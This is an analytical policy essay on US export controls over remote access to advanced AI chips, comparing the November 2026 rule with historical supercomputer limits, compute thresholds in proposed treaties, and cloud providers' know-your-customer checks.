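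The control covers AI chips above the Bureau's performance limits, computers that contain them, and the related software and technology. US law also claims jurisdiction over advanced chips that foreign companies make with American technology, so a chip can be covered even if a factory in Taiwan made it. Foreign servers that contain these chips are covered too. Under the usual rules, a foreign product with only a small share of controlled US content can fall outside US control, but Morrison Foerster point out that no such minimum applies here.

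The supplier must apply for a licence if it has "knowledge" that a data centre will provide a significant amount of compute to companies with a headquarters or ultimate parent in Macau or an arms-embargoed country. In American export law, knowledge includes awareness that something is highly probable, and the government can infer it from a deliberate failure to investigate. The rule therefore directs suppliers and data centres to investigate their customers, including indirect owners. A significant amount is more than 12 million units of total processing performance, or about 760 H100s, at one site or across several linked sites.

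The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) covers both direct and indirect access, and compute provided "to or for" the companies concerned, so it should apply even when they go through a reseller. Officials will review applications case by case, so the rule is not a ban, and a government could choose to approve most of them.

The Bureau also uses its old definition of a transfer to regulate rentals that begin long after the chips have arrived. Suppose a data centre in Thailand buys chips to serve local hospitals and two years later rents them to a Chinese AI company. The chips stay in place and keep the same owner, but the Bureau treats the change in end use as an in-country transfer. It requires the owner, the operator or whoever else makes the transfer to get a licence. According to Morrison Foerster, this applies even to an owner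 that had no part in the original export.

The Bureau's authority for the rule may be open to legal argument. In the House debate, the bill's sponsor, Mike Lawler, said that physical export controls did not apply to remote access, and a company fighting the rule could quote him as evidence that the Bureau lacks that authority. The Bureau would presumably answer that it is regulating the chip, not the customer's connection to it. A court may never settle the point, because the Export Control Reform Act exempts the Bureau's decisions from most ordinary judicial review.

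Services that began before the rule are harder to fit into this scheme, because nothing about them changes. A data centre that was already providing a significant amount of compute to a Chinese company has 90 days from 19 November, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence if it wants to continue. If it continues without one, it may "face future export restrictions", so the main threat is being unable to buy more chips. That should worry an operator that plans to expand, but one that already has all the chips it needs and whose only large customer is Chinese might take the risk. The rule also includes claims about whether earlier arrangements of this kind were lawful, which Morrison Foerster call significant but contestable.

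The main exception is for commercial recommender systems, the software that chooses which videos or products to show people. The Bureau says they do not pose the same threat. That is reasonable, but a chip used to rank videos can be switched to training a language model the same day, so the exception works only if someone can tell how the chip is being used. A separate 30-day allowance covers some shipments that were already on their way.

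The other main part of the rule returns to controlling chips by destination. Suppliers now need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whoever the final customer is, because the Bureau thinks diversion is more likely there. The Secretary of Commerce can add other countries. Companies with a US headquarters or parent can still receive chips without this licence if the required reports are filed. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) describes these reports as monthly. The exemption favours American cloud providers over local ones, but the control on end use still applies to them. An American company can therefore ship chips to its data centre in Malaysia without a destination licence, but it needs a licence to rent a thousand H100s there to a Chinese AI developer.

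The Bureau also intends to put pressure on host governments. A country that tolerates evasion could face import restrictions and stricter licensing nationwide. The host government has not agreed to any of this, and it may have no law against renting to Chinese companies and may actively want their business.

The rule also formally repealed the AI Diffusion Rule, which the government had said some 18 months earlier it would not enforce. It replaced the Diffusion Rule's worldwide licence requirement with the earlier requirements for three groups of countries, including those under a US arms embargo, and added the five named above.

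### Data centres inside the United States

The rule is unclear about whether it covers data centres in the United States. One passage refers to data centres "wherever located", which seems to include them. But the document's summary refers to "overseas data centers", and the accompanying press release, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), gives the aim as stopping evasion through "third countries".

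The rule is better read as not covering data centres in the United States. The words "wherever located" describe the data centre, but a licence is required only when somebody exports a chip, re-exports it or transfers it within a foreign country. A company that sells a chip to a data centre in Virginia does none of these. If the data centre later takes on a Chinese customer, the chip's end use changes, but the change happens in the United States, so it is not an in-country transfer, which has to take place abroad. Rogelberg's account, published three weeks after the rule took effect, also treats this gap as open.

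American data centres might still affect whether a provider needs a licence, because of the provision on linked sites. A provider could serve a Chinese customer with 600 H100s in Virginia and 300 in Malaysia, joined so that they work as one system. Together the two sites exceed the threshold, though neither does alone. If the Bureau counts the American chips towards the total, the provider would need a licence for the ones in Malaysia. It could avoid this by running the whole service from Virginia, which would put it outside the rule.

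That might suit the United States, because a foreign customer renting chips in Virginia is easier to monitor and cut off than one renting them in Johor, and the rent goes to an American company. But this would be an argument for monitoring foreign customers at home, which the November rule does not set up. The rule is also weaker as a way to deny compute to a rival's military because it doesn't cover chips in the United States, which has more of them than any other country.

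### Three hard cases

The table shows how the law applies to a Singapore subsidiary of a Chinese company, to a finished model that customers use through an interface, and to a customer's own servers in rented space. It assumes that rentals exceed the rule's threshold and that nobody knows of a weapons use.

| Case | Before November 2026 | Under the November 2026 rule | Under the House bill |
|---|---|---|---|
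| The subsidiary buys chips for use in Singapore | Licence required, though in doubt for a year | Licence required | Little change |
| The subsidiary rents chips in Malaysia | No licence | Licence required to supply the data centre | Commerce could require a licence for access |
| The subsidiary rents chips in Virginia | No licence | Probably no licence | Commerce could require a licence for access |
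| A Chinese company uses a finished model through an interface | No licence | Unclear | Commerce could probably require a licence |
| The subsidiary keeps its own servers in rented space in Malaysia | Licence required to obtain the chips | Licence required to obtain the chips; position of existing servers unclear | Commerce could require a licence for logging in from abroad |

In the earlier hypothetical case, a Singapore software company with a parent in China rents machines in Malaysia. This case seems easy to decide because the rule counts a subsidiary's ultimate parent. If the company rents all 1,000 chips and they are H100s, their total processing performance is about 15.8 million units, well over the limit. The leasing firm in Luxembourg, the operator in Malaysia and the provider in Singapore would all have reason to worry about who was responsible for getting the licence.

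The case becomes harder if the company restructures. Suppose the founders move its headquarters from Shenzhen to Singapore and put a Singapore holding company at the top, while most of the engineers and investors stay in China. Under the rule, data centres are supposed to check for Chinese ownership and control, but the licence requirement depends on the location of the headquarters and the ultimate parent. A genuine move might therefore take the company outside the rule, and officials would have to decide whether this one was genuine. The House bill avoids part of the problem because it applies to any foreign person. However, if the company rented through a subsidiary incorporated in Delaware, that subsidiary would generally be a US person under export law, and the Commerce Department would have to rely on the fact that the people logging in were foreigners in Shenzhen.

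A company that uses a finished model through an interface is using the chips that run the model, but it cannot choose what program they run. This is close to what the Bureau permitted in its older opinions on software, where the user could run a program but not take it away. The November rule does not clearly include or exclude this kind of use. The phrase "direct or indirect access to a significant volume of computing power" could cover a Chinese company whose queries keep a thousand chips busy, and the Bureau says it is concerned about running advanced models as well as training them. However, the rule's summary emphasises training, and few people would describe using a chatbot as renting a computer.

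If the rule does not cover interfaces, a cyber unit that wants to run many agents can buy millions of answers from a model, though the model's developer may notice and refuse. If the rule does cover them, developers would have to add up the compute used to answer each customer's questions, which may be spread across several data centres. The House bill would leave less doubt about the government's power, because software is an item in its own right and the model is software. The department could then control access to particular models, regardless of which chips they run on.

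In colocation, the customer owns the servers and the data centre supplies space, power, cooling and a network connection, so the operator is arguably not providing compute at all. This matters little for new chips, because a Chinese subsidiary needs a licence to obtain them anywhere outside the United States. But subsidiaries also bought chips in the year before May 2026, when the rules were unclear. Guidance issued that month did not stop their use, and it is unclear whether the operator of a data centre that houses them must now apply for a licence as a provider of compute.

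Neither the headquarters requirement nor the November rule would apply to the same servers in Virginia. The American arm of a Chinese company could buy chips from an American dealer, install them in a rented hall and let staff in China log in. The House bill would cover that access, since the staff would be foreign persons using an American item over a network. A law that regulates cloud services might not, because nobody in this arrangement sells one.

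### European, British and Chinese law

European law defines export similarly. The EU's 2021 Dual-Use Regulation covers physical goods and the electronic transmission of software and technology, including making them available to people outside the Union. A German firm that lets a customer in China open a controlled design file may therefore need a licence, wherever the server is. But the definition does not mention computing time, and a customer who only uses a chip in Frankfurt receives neither software nor technology from its owner.

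The regulation does control technical assistance, which includes "any other technical service". The control applies when the assistance relates to listed goods and to certain uses, among them weapons of mass destruction and military uses in countries under an arms embargo. A national authority might try to apply it to the rental of machines for a missile programme. Applying it to an ordinary AI company with no known military customer would be hard to justify. Britain's Export Control Order of 2008 likewise covers electronic transfers of software and technology but does not mention rented computing power.

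In practice, the American rule applies in both places if the chips are American or were made abroad with American technology. Even if European law allowed a provider in Frankfurt to rent 2,000 H100s to a Chinese developer, the provider could still need the US government's permission to get or use the chips for that purpose. The German government would have had no say in the threshold or the list of customers.

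China took a different approach on 16 October 2026, when it proposed controls on exports of 23 AI technologies, including some that involve models, agents and computing clusters. AsiaOne reported in *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) that the draft covers placing a restricted model on servers overseas but exempts access through websites, apps and programming interfaces. It also exempts technology already public through papers or open-source releases. Until the final list takes effect, companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance, according to *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (ChinaTalk, 2026).

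Under this draft, a Chinese company would be exporting a restricted model if it copied the model to a data centre in Frankfurt, but not if it kept the model in Hangzhou and let German customers send it questions. This is very close to the American position from 2009 to 2014, which allowed remote use as long as the software was not sent abroad. The draft also suits Chinese commercial interests, because companies can keep selling AI services abroad while the government keeps control of the models.

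The Chinese and American rules have different aims, so they do not directly compete. China's draft is meant to stop others from obtaining its technology, and someone who can only ask a model questions has not obtained it. The American rule is meant to stop others from benefiting from a large number of chips, so it matters little whether they obtain the chips themselves. Two governments could therefore agree on the wording of a deal on "AI exports" and still disagree about whether a rented training run violated it.

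## How much computing power should trigger control

A rule covering every rented chip would affect hospitals, film studios and students, so governments set a compute threshold, a quantity above which the rule applies. The November 2026 rule sets it at 12 million units of total processing performance. The threshold is a proxy for what a customer could do with the machines, which officials can't measure in advance. They can, however, add up the chips before any work begins. But the amount of computing needed for a given result keeps changing, as the United States found when it tried to control supercomputers.

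### The supercomputer limits

In the 1980s the United States and its allies restricted computer sales to the Soviet bloc through CoCom, the committee that coordinated Western export controls. The United States had a separate supercomputer agreement with Japan, the other leading maker. India was outside both blocs, and in 1987 the United States let it buy a Cray supercomputer for monsoon forecasting, but the model was smaller than India wanted and came with strict conditions on use. India responded by setting up a state centre to build its own machines from many ordinary processors, and had one by 1991.

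By the 1990s US officials classified computers by millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). Like TPP, this was a peak rate calculated from a machine's design, and it did not measure how fast the machine would run a particular program. *Revisions to the Export Administration Regulations* (1996), from the Bureau of Export Administration (now the Bureau of Industry and Security), divided countries into four tiers, with China, India and Russia in the third. A civilian buyer in that tier could get a computer of up to 7,000 MTOPS without an individual licence, but a military buyer needed one for anything above 2,000 MTOPS.

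The bureau expected computers of up to 7,000 MTOPS to be widely available within two years, and it thought machines of 10,000 MTOPS and above had a significant number of strategic uses. *Building on the Basics*, a 1995 Stanford study by Seymour Goodman, Peter Wolcott and Grey Burkhart, had set out the reasoning. A limit is worth having only if it lies above the speed of machines whose spread nobody can prevent and below the speed that an important military task requires. If the machines that nobody can control become fast enough for that task, no useful limit exists for it.

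Congress's auditor, now called the Government Accountability Office (GAO), doubted that the first level had risen so far. GAO's *Export Controls* (1998) found two significant limitations in the Stanford study, a key element in the decision to relax the controls. GAO also concluded that third-tier countries could not freely buy machines above 2,000 MTOPS from foreign suppliers. Its criticism of the evidence was fair, but the limits were soon far out of date.

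| Date | Limit for a civilian buyer in China | Multiple of the 1996 limit |
|---|---|---|
| January 1996 | 7,000 MTOPS | 1 |
| August 2000 | 28,000 MTOPS | 4 |
| 2001 | 85,000 MTOPS | 12 |
| January 2002 | 190,000 MTOPS | 27 |

The limit doubled about every 15 months over those six years, but it mostly followed the market. McLoughlin and Fergusson (2006) noted in *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy*, written for the US Congress, that most new desktop computers in 2004 ran at 6,000 to 12,000 MTOPS. Many would have needed a licence for China under the 1996 rule.

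### How clusters got round them

Another problem, besides faster desktops, was that buyers could join ordinary machines together. GAO's *Export Controls* (2000) reported that clusters built from readily available parts had reached about 70,000 MTOPS, two and a half times the limit President Clinton announced in August 2000. One of the clusters it pictured was at the Nehru Centre for Advanced Scientific Research in India. Another Indian facility, already on the US blacklist for weapons proliferation, was advertising its own cluster design.

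Since the licence requirement applied to each computer separately, a buyer could import a hundred machines below the limit and connect them. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory warned, in an analysis GAO quoted, that ignoring this possibility "leads to a false sense of security". Officials at Los Alamos, another weapons laboratory, pointed out that running a cluster was harder than building one. Without a vendor's software, staff had to schedule hundreds of jobs and move the data by hand. Clusters were imperfect substitutes for a supercomputer, but good enough for GAO to call the control system ineffective.

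GAO also reported that government and industry experts considered MTOPS outdated and invalid. A Commerce Department advisory committee had examined three alternatives, but none solved the clustering problem. In April 2006 the government replaced MTOPS with "adjusted peak performance", set out in the Federal Register's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006). The new measure counts only arithmetic on numbers of 64 bits or more. It multiplies a processor's speed by 0.9 if it is a vector processor, which applies one instruction to a long row of numbers, and by 0.3 otherwise. The unit is the weighted teraflop. A teraflop is a trillion operations a second.

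Weighted teraflops, which are based on 64-bit arithmetic, were a sensible measure for weapons simulation but are a poor one for AI. In 2006, the supercomputer limit for China was 0.75 weighted teraflops. Nvidia's B300, one of the most powerful AI chips in the world, is weak at 64-bit arithmetic and would fall below that limit, scoring about 0.4 with the lower weight. The older H100 would score more than 25 times the limit.

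### Logs, inspections and remote users

The buyer of a computer above the limit could still get a licence by agreeing to conditions. BXA listed 36 safeguards that officials could choose from. These included requiring the buyer to post security staff at the computer to inspect the usage logs daily, read programs where necessary and halt any run that broke the licence terms. The operating system would record how each approved program behaved, to give inspectors a statistical profile of it. Officials could also cap the monthly processor time, demand quarterly visits from an independent auditor and send their own inspectors at short notice.

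These controls covered remote access from the start. The 1996 list generally barred terminals outside the computer centre unless the bureau authorised them. Authorised terminals got minimal computing resources, and data sent from outside had to go through a separate processor for examination. But officials could require the exporter to have its own remote connection to inspect work in progress and audit everything the computer did.

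Later plans were shorter but kept the main idea. BIS's *Security Safeguard Plans (SSPs)* required buyers to keep two years of logs and forbade "remote computational access" without permission. It defined computational access as the ability to create, load or execute a program. Retrieving stored data or entering a bank transaction into an approved program did not count. Under that definition, someone who only sends questions to a finished model would probably not have computational access. The November 2026 rule leaves this point unclear. It is less clear how the definition would apply to a customer who asks an AI agent to write and run code on the provider's machine.

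Applicants for a licence also had to tell BIS where any remote users were and what access they would have, and each remote site might have to sign its own addendum. Officials assessed expansions by total capacity, so buyers could not avoid the controls by expanding in stages. If a centre with 0.70 weighted teraflops applied to add 0.50, officials assessed the application at 1.2. This rule covered clustering at a site that already needed a licence, but not at a site assembled entirely from uncontrolled parts.

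The regulations still required safeguard plans for high-performance computers in August 2026, according to CustomsMobile's copy. It is hard to say how well the plans worked. McLoughlin and Fergusson reported that many critics thought the government's checks after shipment were ineffective, while others thought the machines were too common to be worth restricting. The plans assumed one computer in one secure building, with a known group of users and a short list of approved programs. A large cloud provider has thousands of customers, who bring their own software and change it daily.

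### Limits on capacity and limits on training runs

The supercomputer limits all applied to capacity, meaning how fast a machine could work. An agreement could instead limit the total computation used in one training run, however many chips the developer uses and however long they take. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) treats exceeding each kind of limit as a separate violation, since an agreement could forbid data centres above a certain capacity, training runs above a certain number of FLOP, or both.

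The November rule limits capacity. TPP is speed multiplied by bit length, so dividing the threshold by 16 gives the speed at 16 bits:

12,000,000 ÷ 16 = 750,000 trillion, or 7.5 × 10¹⁷ operations per second.

An H100 performs 9.895 × 10¹⁴ of these operations per second, so the threshold equals about 758 H100s, or about 333 of the newer B200s. The Shanghai start-up that used 2,300 Blackwell chips in Indonesia had roughly seven times the threshold.

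To turn this into a limit on training, assume that the chips achieve 40% of their peak speed, which is reasonable for a well-run job. The useful rate is then 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per second, and a run of 10²⁵ FLOP takes

10²⁵ ÷ (3 × 10¹⁷) ≈ 3.3 × 10⁷ seconds, or about 386 days.

The table gives other sizes of run. The 16-chip column is there because one proposed treaty uses that figure.

| Size of training run | At the November threshold (758 H100s) | On 16 H100s |
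|---|---|---|
| 10²² FLOP | 9 hours | 18 days |
| 10²⁴ FLOP | 39 days | 5 years |
| 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP (estimate for DeepSeek-R1) | 5 months | 20 years |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | 1 year | 50 years |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 10½ years | 500 years |

A developer that trains with 8-bit numbers, as some now do for much of the computation, could roughly halve these times. Even then, a customer just below the threshold could not complete a 10²⁶ FLOP training run in any useful time. That customer could still complete a run the size of the one behind DeepSeek-R1, a leading Chinese model of early 2025.

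Because TPP is a rate, the threshold also doesn't depend on how long the customer keeps the chips. Suppose one Chinese company rents 5,000 H100s for a day and another rents 700 for a year. The first does about 1.7 × 10²³ FLOP and the second about 8.7 × 10²⁴, or 50 times as much, but only the first is over the threshold. A limit based on the total FLOP used in a training run would correctly treat the second as larger.

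A limit on the compute used in a training run is much harder to apply than a limit on chips. A supplier can count chips before it ships them, but nobody knows the length of a run until it ends, and the developer may be the only one who knows the total. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that public estimates of the compute used to train the company's Claude models had typically been too high. The parties would also have to agree on what belongs in the total. A developer may spend a lot of compute on failed attempts, on generating practice problems with another model, or on further training of a model it finished a year ago. If those don't count, a developer could keep almost any run under the limit by assigning enough of its compute to these categories.

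A capacity limit also covers work other than training, such as running agents or factoring keys. For an export control, which has to work before the chips leave the factory, I expect most regulators to prefer a capacity limit for that reason alone.

### Adding up linked data centres

The old per-machine limits failed because buyers could join machines together, so the November rule counts linked data centres as one. According to Morrison Foerster, data centres are linked if a network lets them share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. Two sites in Malaysia with 500 H100s each are below the threshold separately, but if linked they count as 1,000 chips and exceed the threshold by about a third.

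Read literally, the definition could cover a large cloud provider's whole network, since much of what such a provider sells involves moving work and copies of data between sites. A small company's two unconnected buildings would be assessed separately. Morrison Foerster advise operators to consider whether the government might aggregate their sites, and whether to separate the machines that serve Chinese customers from the rest. They also suggest commenting on the threshold and the aggregation method before the comment period closes on 19 January 2027.

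Training a large model is hard to split between unlinked sites because the chips have to exchange results constantly. Researchers have found ways to train across distant sites that exchange updates much less often, but these methods are harder to use and can be somewhat less efficient. Other work is much easier to split. Most of the effort in factoring an RSA key divides into pieces that need no contact with one another, and so does the work of a thousand agents probing a thousand networks. A customer could split this work between two unlinked sites, or between two providers, with little loss of efficiency.

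It is also unclear whether the threshold applies to each customer separately or to all customers combined. In its introduction to the rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security refers to compute supplied to "companies" in one place and to "an entity" in another. If the threshold applies to each customer separately, a provider could rent 700 H100s to each of ten unrelated Chinese firms without a licence. If their use is combined, the provider would need a licence to supply any firm after the second, and each firm's access would depend on how much the others rent.

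### The limits proposed for treaties

Proposals for international agreements often set much lower limits, because they aim to prevent the creation of superintelligence rather than to constrain a rival's army. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would prohibit any training run above 10²⁴ FLOP and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. It would also forbid anyone to keep more than 16 H100s, or the equivalent, outside a monitored facility.

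These limits fit together quite well. As the table above shows, an unmonitored group with 16 H100s would need five years for a prohibited run, which is long enough for someone to find out or for equipment to fail. But the group could pass 10²² in less than three weeks, so the capacity limit does not enforce the monitoring requirement by itself. The November rule allows 47 times as many chips, and a customer just below its threshold would need 39 days for a run that the treaty prohibits.

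The treaty's limits are low partly because Scher and colleagues think that nobody knows how much training would produce a dangerous model and that setting the limits too high would be a disaster. They acknowledge that DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, at about 4 and 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, are only slightly above the prohibited level. By contrast, the AI Diffusion Rule, which the November rule repealed, put the frontier at 10²⁶ FLOP, ten times the level of GPT-4 and similar models, according to CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework*. The two thresholds differ a hundredfold mostly because they are meant to address different dangers, so better measurement would not remove the gap.

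### Whether compute still tracks capability

All of these limits are based on the premise that more compute produces a more capable model. That is true if the method stays the same, but methods improve quickly. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimated that algorithmic efficiency was rising about sixfold a year, so a developer could match a result a year later with about a sixth of the compute.

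If that rate applied to the November threshold, the 386-day run at 10²⁵ FLOP would take 64 days after one year and 11 days after two, with no change in the chips. The estimate is uncertain, and a customer in Shenzhen would have to know the better methods, some of which companies keep secret. Some improvements may also help only very large runs. But even half that rate would cut the 386 days to about 43 in two years.

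Kaplan gives more direct evidence. He wrote that algorithmic progress had dominated the recent growth in capabilities, and that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train. A control that began at 10²⁶ would have missed them. Kaplan still called compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. These claims are compatible because developers find better methods by running experiments, which use chips. His evidence therefore weakens the case for limits on training runs, which don't cover most experiments, more than the case for limits on capacity, which restrict experiments along with all other uses of chips.

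How a government should respond depends on what it wants to prevent. If it wants to keep a rival some distance behind the leaders, more efficient training matters less, since the leaders benefit from the same improvements and have more chips to use them on. If it wants to deny a particular capability, such as finding and exploiting software flaws automatically, a fixed limit becomes less effective every year. The Bureau of Industry and Security justifies its rule mainly by the second aim. It says advanced models could support better weapons of mass destruction, cyber-espionage, the theft of algorithms and disinformation.

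Models can also gain capability after training. A developer can let a model reason for longer, make many attempts at a problem and keep the best one, or set a team of agents to work on it. All of this uses inference, which a limit on training runs does not count. A capacity limit covers inference too, but a threshold of 758 H100s still allows a lot of it. At roughly ten agents per chip for a model with 100 billion parameters, a customer just below the threshold could run about 7,500 agents at once.

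TPP is an even cruder guide to uses outside AI. If the GPUs in the recent factoring records were comparable to H100s, a customer with 758 of them could repeat the RSA-896 calculation in about two weeks and factor a 1,024-bit key in a little over a year. For weapons simulation, 758 H100s would provide about 5 × 10¹⁶ 64-bit operations a second, nearly the peak of the world's fastest supercomputer in 2013. B300s with the same total TPP would provide less than a hundredth of that.

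### Thresholds as a first filter, and how to revise them

Defenders of thresholds accept most of these points but reply that a threshold only has to identify the cases that deserve a closer look. In *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), for example, Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler recommend compute as an initial filter for regulators but warn against using it alone to decide what precautions a model needs. The November rule works partly this way because it includes case-by-case review.

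I find this persuasive for frontier training, because few harmless customers need hundreds of top-end chips and the provider can count them easily. I find it much less so for factoring, cyber operations and small military models, where the dangerous cases may never reach the limit. Customers can also learn from a published limit how much they can rent without attracting attention, so someone with a reason to hide will rent 700 H100s rather than 800.

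The other reply is that governments can revise the number. They can, and Scher and colleagues would allow changes even after their treaty took effect, but the supercomputer limits are a discouraging precedent. A law of November 1997 required the president to justify each change in a report to Congress covering whether other countries could supply such machines, all militarily significant uses at the new level, and how those uses would affect national security. In 2000, GAO found that the reports considered individual computers but not clusters, covered only selected military uses and did not say how specific uses would affect security. GAO's *Export Controls* (2002) called for more thorough analysis when the limit rose to 190,000 MTOPS. GAO's *President's Justification of the High Performance Computer Control Threshold* (2006) again found that the president had not fully met the law's requirements.

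Availability ended up determining the limit partly because it was much easier to find out which computers were on sale than which countries could make productive use of them. A 1998 study by Goodman, Wolcott and Patrick Homer, which the Defense Department relied on, concluded that neither the researchers nor the government knew enough to judge who could.

Revising the threshold well today would require better information. Officials would have to choose which capabilities they want to deny and regularly test new models for them, including small and freely downloadable ones. They would then have to find the least compute that has been enough to train and to run a model with those capabilities, figures that developers often keep secret. If a freely downloadable model already had a capability, limiting training runs would no longer deny it, though limiting how many copies a customer can run might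 still be worthwhile.

A bigger difficulty is that algorithmic progress calls for lowering the limit over time, whereas the supercomputer limits were raised, which pleased manufacturers and made licensing officers' work easier. To offset a sixfold annual gain, the November threshold would have to fall from 758 H100s to about 126 after one year, 21 after two, and fewer than four after three. The two-year figure is close to the 16 that Scher and colleagues propose. Each cut would bring installed machines and signed contracts under control, and the later cuts would also cover ordinary university departments.

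Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) concluded in *How to Catch a GPU* that, as a limit falls, monitoring known facilities and tracking new chips would remain feasible, though more expensive, but finding hidden facilities would not. Satellites reliably detect data centres above about 10 megawatts, or roughly 10,000 H100s, which is 13 times the November threshold. Rented chips are easier to police than owned ones because the provider knows where its machines are and meters what each customer uses. As limits fall, a threshold for rented chips therefore stays practical for longer than one for chips that a state owns and hides, provided that the provider knows who the customer is.

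## What cloud providers can know about customers and their work

A cloud provider can try to find out who its customer is, how much compute the customer uses and what the machines are computing. It can know one of these without knowing the others, though monitoring proposals often treat them as one task. In the hypothetical case from the first section, the provider in Singapore would know to the hour how long its customer had used the 1,000 chips. It might not know that the customer's parent company made drones in China, and it could not easily find out that the training images showed vehicles.

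### Who the customer is

Know-your-customer (KYC) checks come from banking. American banks must identify their customers and the people who own or control them, examine risky customers more closely, and report suspicious activity to the Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN). *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) proposed similar duties for companies that rent out large amounts of AI compute. Microsoft had already made a similar proposal. At the time, US cloud providers did not have to verify customers' identities before giving them access to advanced chips.

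Under this scheme, a provider would collect a company's registration documents, tax number and directors' names, check them against government registers, and ask in general terms what the compute was for. It would report customers that matched a high-risk profile, for example because their funding was unclear or because they exchanged a lot of data with a country of concern. The duties would apply only above a compute threshold, which Egan and Heim suggested setting at about the amount used to train GPT-4.

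The provider would also have to identify the customer's beneficial owners, the people who ultimately own or control it. FinCEN's definition covers anyone who exercises substantial control over a company or owns at least 25% of it. If five partners own 20% each, none of them meets the ownership test, and the provider would have to work out who exercises substantial control.

US chip controls depend instead on where a company and its ultimate parent have their headquarters, as CM Trade Law's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) explains. The controls clearly cover a large listed company in Shenzhen, even if it has no beneficial owner under the 25% test. If one person in Shenzhen owns all of a Singapore company that has no corporate parent, the controls may not cover it. A provider that copied the banks' questionnaire could therefore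 collect a lot of information and still not know whether it needs a licence.

Banks have struggled with shell companies, which can hide who owns a business. Egan and Heim pointed to a federal requirement, due to start in January 2024, for companies registered in the United States to report the people who control them. In March 2025 the Treasury exempted American companies, so a Delaware subsidiary of a foreign firm does not have to file this report. Ownership can also change after a check, so a compute scheme would have to decide how often to repeat it. WilmerHale's *FinCEN Proposes Revisions to Beneficial Owner Information Collection* (2026) describes a proposal to change how often financial institutions must collect ownership information for business accounts.

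Resale of capacity causes more trouble than any of this. A provider may lease a block of machines to another company, which divides it up and rents it to customers the provider doesn't know. Tang (2026), in *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access*, describes Megaspeed International, a Singapore-based company that supplies Chinese firms with computing power from chips in Southeast Asian data centres. Megaspeed is also suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China. Anyone who checked only the name on the contract would have found a company in Singapore. Egan and Heim propose that providers investigate such resellers where relevant, but a provider has a contract only with the reseller and must rely on it for its customers' names.

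### From the 2024 proposal to the rules of 2026

The US government took up the idea quickly. President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI told the Commerce Department to propose rules requiring American IaaS providers to report foreign customers who trained large models that could help with malicious cyber activity. Heim and Egan (2023), in *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure-as-a-Service (IaaS)*, note that the order set an initial threshold of 10²⁶ operations and also called for checks by foreign resellers of American services. The department's proposal, published in January 2024, would have explicitly required US providers to verify the identity of foreign customers, according to *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024).

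The department does not appear to have issued a final version. President Trump revoked the Biden order in January 2025, which removed the basis for the reports on large training runs. The identity checks were based on a separate order that Trump had signed in January 2021, so a later administration could have kept them without the reports.

For a short time there was also some guidance for data centres inside the United States. The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 included a "red flag", a warning sign that exporters should investigate, for cases where an American cloud provider trains an advanced model for the US subsidiary of a foreign company and then hands over the weights. Faegre Drinker (2025) described the red flag as a way to help providers spot possible diversion. It accompanied a control on model weights that the November 2026 rule has since removed.

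The January 2026 policy on H200 chips made customer checks a condition of exports. To have its application reviewed case by case, an American exporter must send the Bureau of Industry and Security a description of the Chinese buyer's know-your-customer (KYC) procedures and a list of intended remote users. The exporter must also certify that no military or military-intelligence user will get remote access. A buyer that rents out the machines needs the Bureau's agreement to pass the weights of a model trained on them to anyone the exporter has not disclosed. The buyer also may not let a barred user access such a model remotely.

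These conditions go further than most proposals because they cover the finished model as well as the machines. But they rely heavily on the Chinese buyer, which gives the exporter the names of the remote users and has to keep China's armed forces off its machines on behalf of the US government. The Bureau says it will routinely confirm the certifications by methods it thinks appropriate, but does not specify them. It expected about 100 more applications a year and about 28 extra hours of paperwork, or 17 minutes per application, which is too little time to find out who owns a list of foreign companies.

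Tang reports that the November 2026 rule extends the checks to overseas data centres that serve companies from China, Russia, Iran or Cuba, and that these data centres must identify their end users. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security, the rule was written by and at the direction of the Treasury and the National Security Council. The Treasury has decades of experience with customer checks at banks, which may be why the rule calls for companies to look into indirect ownership. Even with this rule, the United States places no general duty on American providers to identify the foreign customers of their domestic data centres.

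### How much compute the customer uses

Providers have much better information about how much computing customers use, since they bill by use. They usually charge for AI chips by the chip-hour, which is one chip for one hour, and record which machines each customer had and for how long. According to *Governing Through the Cloud*, it is very difficult or impossible for customers to alter these records, whereas they can fake much of what they tell a provider about themselves.

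A provider can estimate a customer's total computation from the bill by multiplying the chip-hours by the chip's peak speed and by the share of that peak it probably reached. At 40% of its peak, an H100 does about 1.4 × 10¹⁸ FLOP an hour, so a training run of 10²⁵ FLOP takes about 7 million chip-hours. At $3.50 an hour, roughly what Eric Lu assumed in costing the RSA-260 calculation, the bill would be about $25 million, which no provider is likely to overlook.

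Egan and Heim want providers to start their checks before a customer reaches the threshold. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari 2026) describes a version in which the provider sets warnings at fixed fractions of the threshold. If the threshold were 10²⁵ FLOP and the warning came at half of that, a customer using 5,000 H100s would trigger it after 29 days. The provider would then have another 29 days to identify the customer.

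The total chip-hours billed give only an upper limit on the computing used for any single piece of work. A customer billed for 7 million chip-hours might have trained one large model or a hundred small ones, or left the machines idle. Providers can better estimate how much computing was done by using on-chip counters that record the number of instructions executed, or by measuring memory traffic and power.

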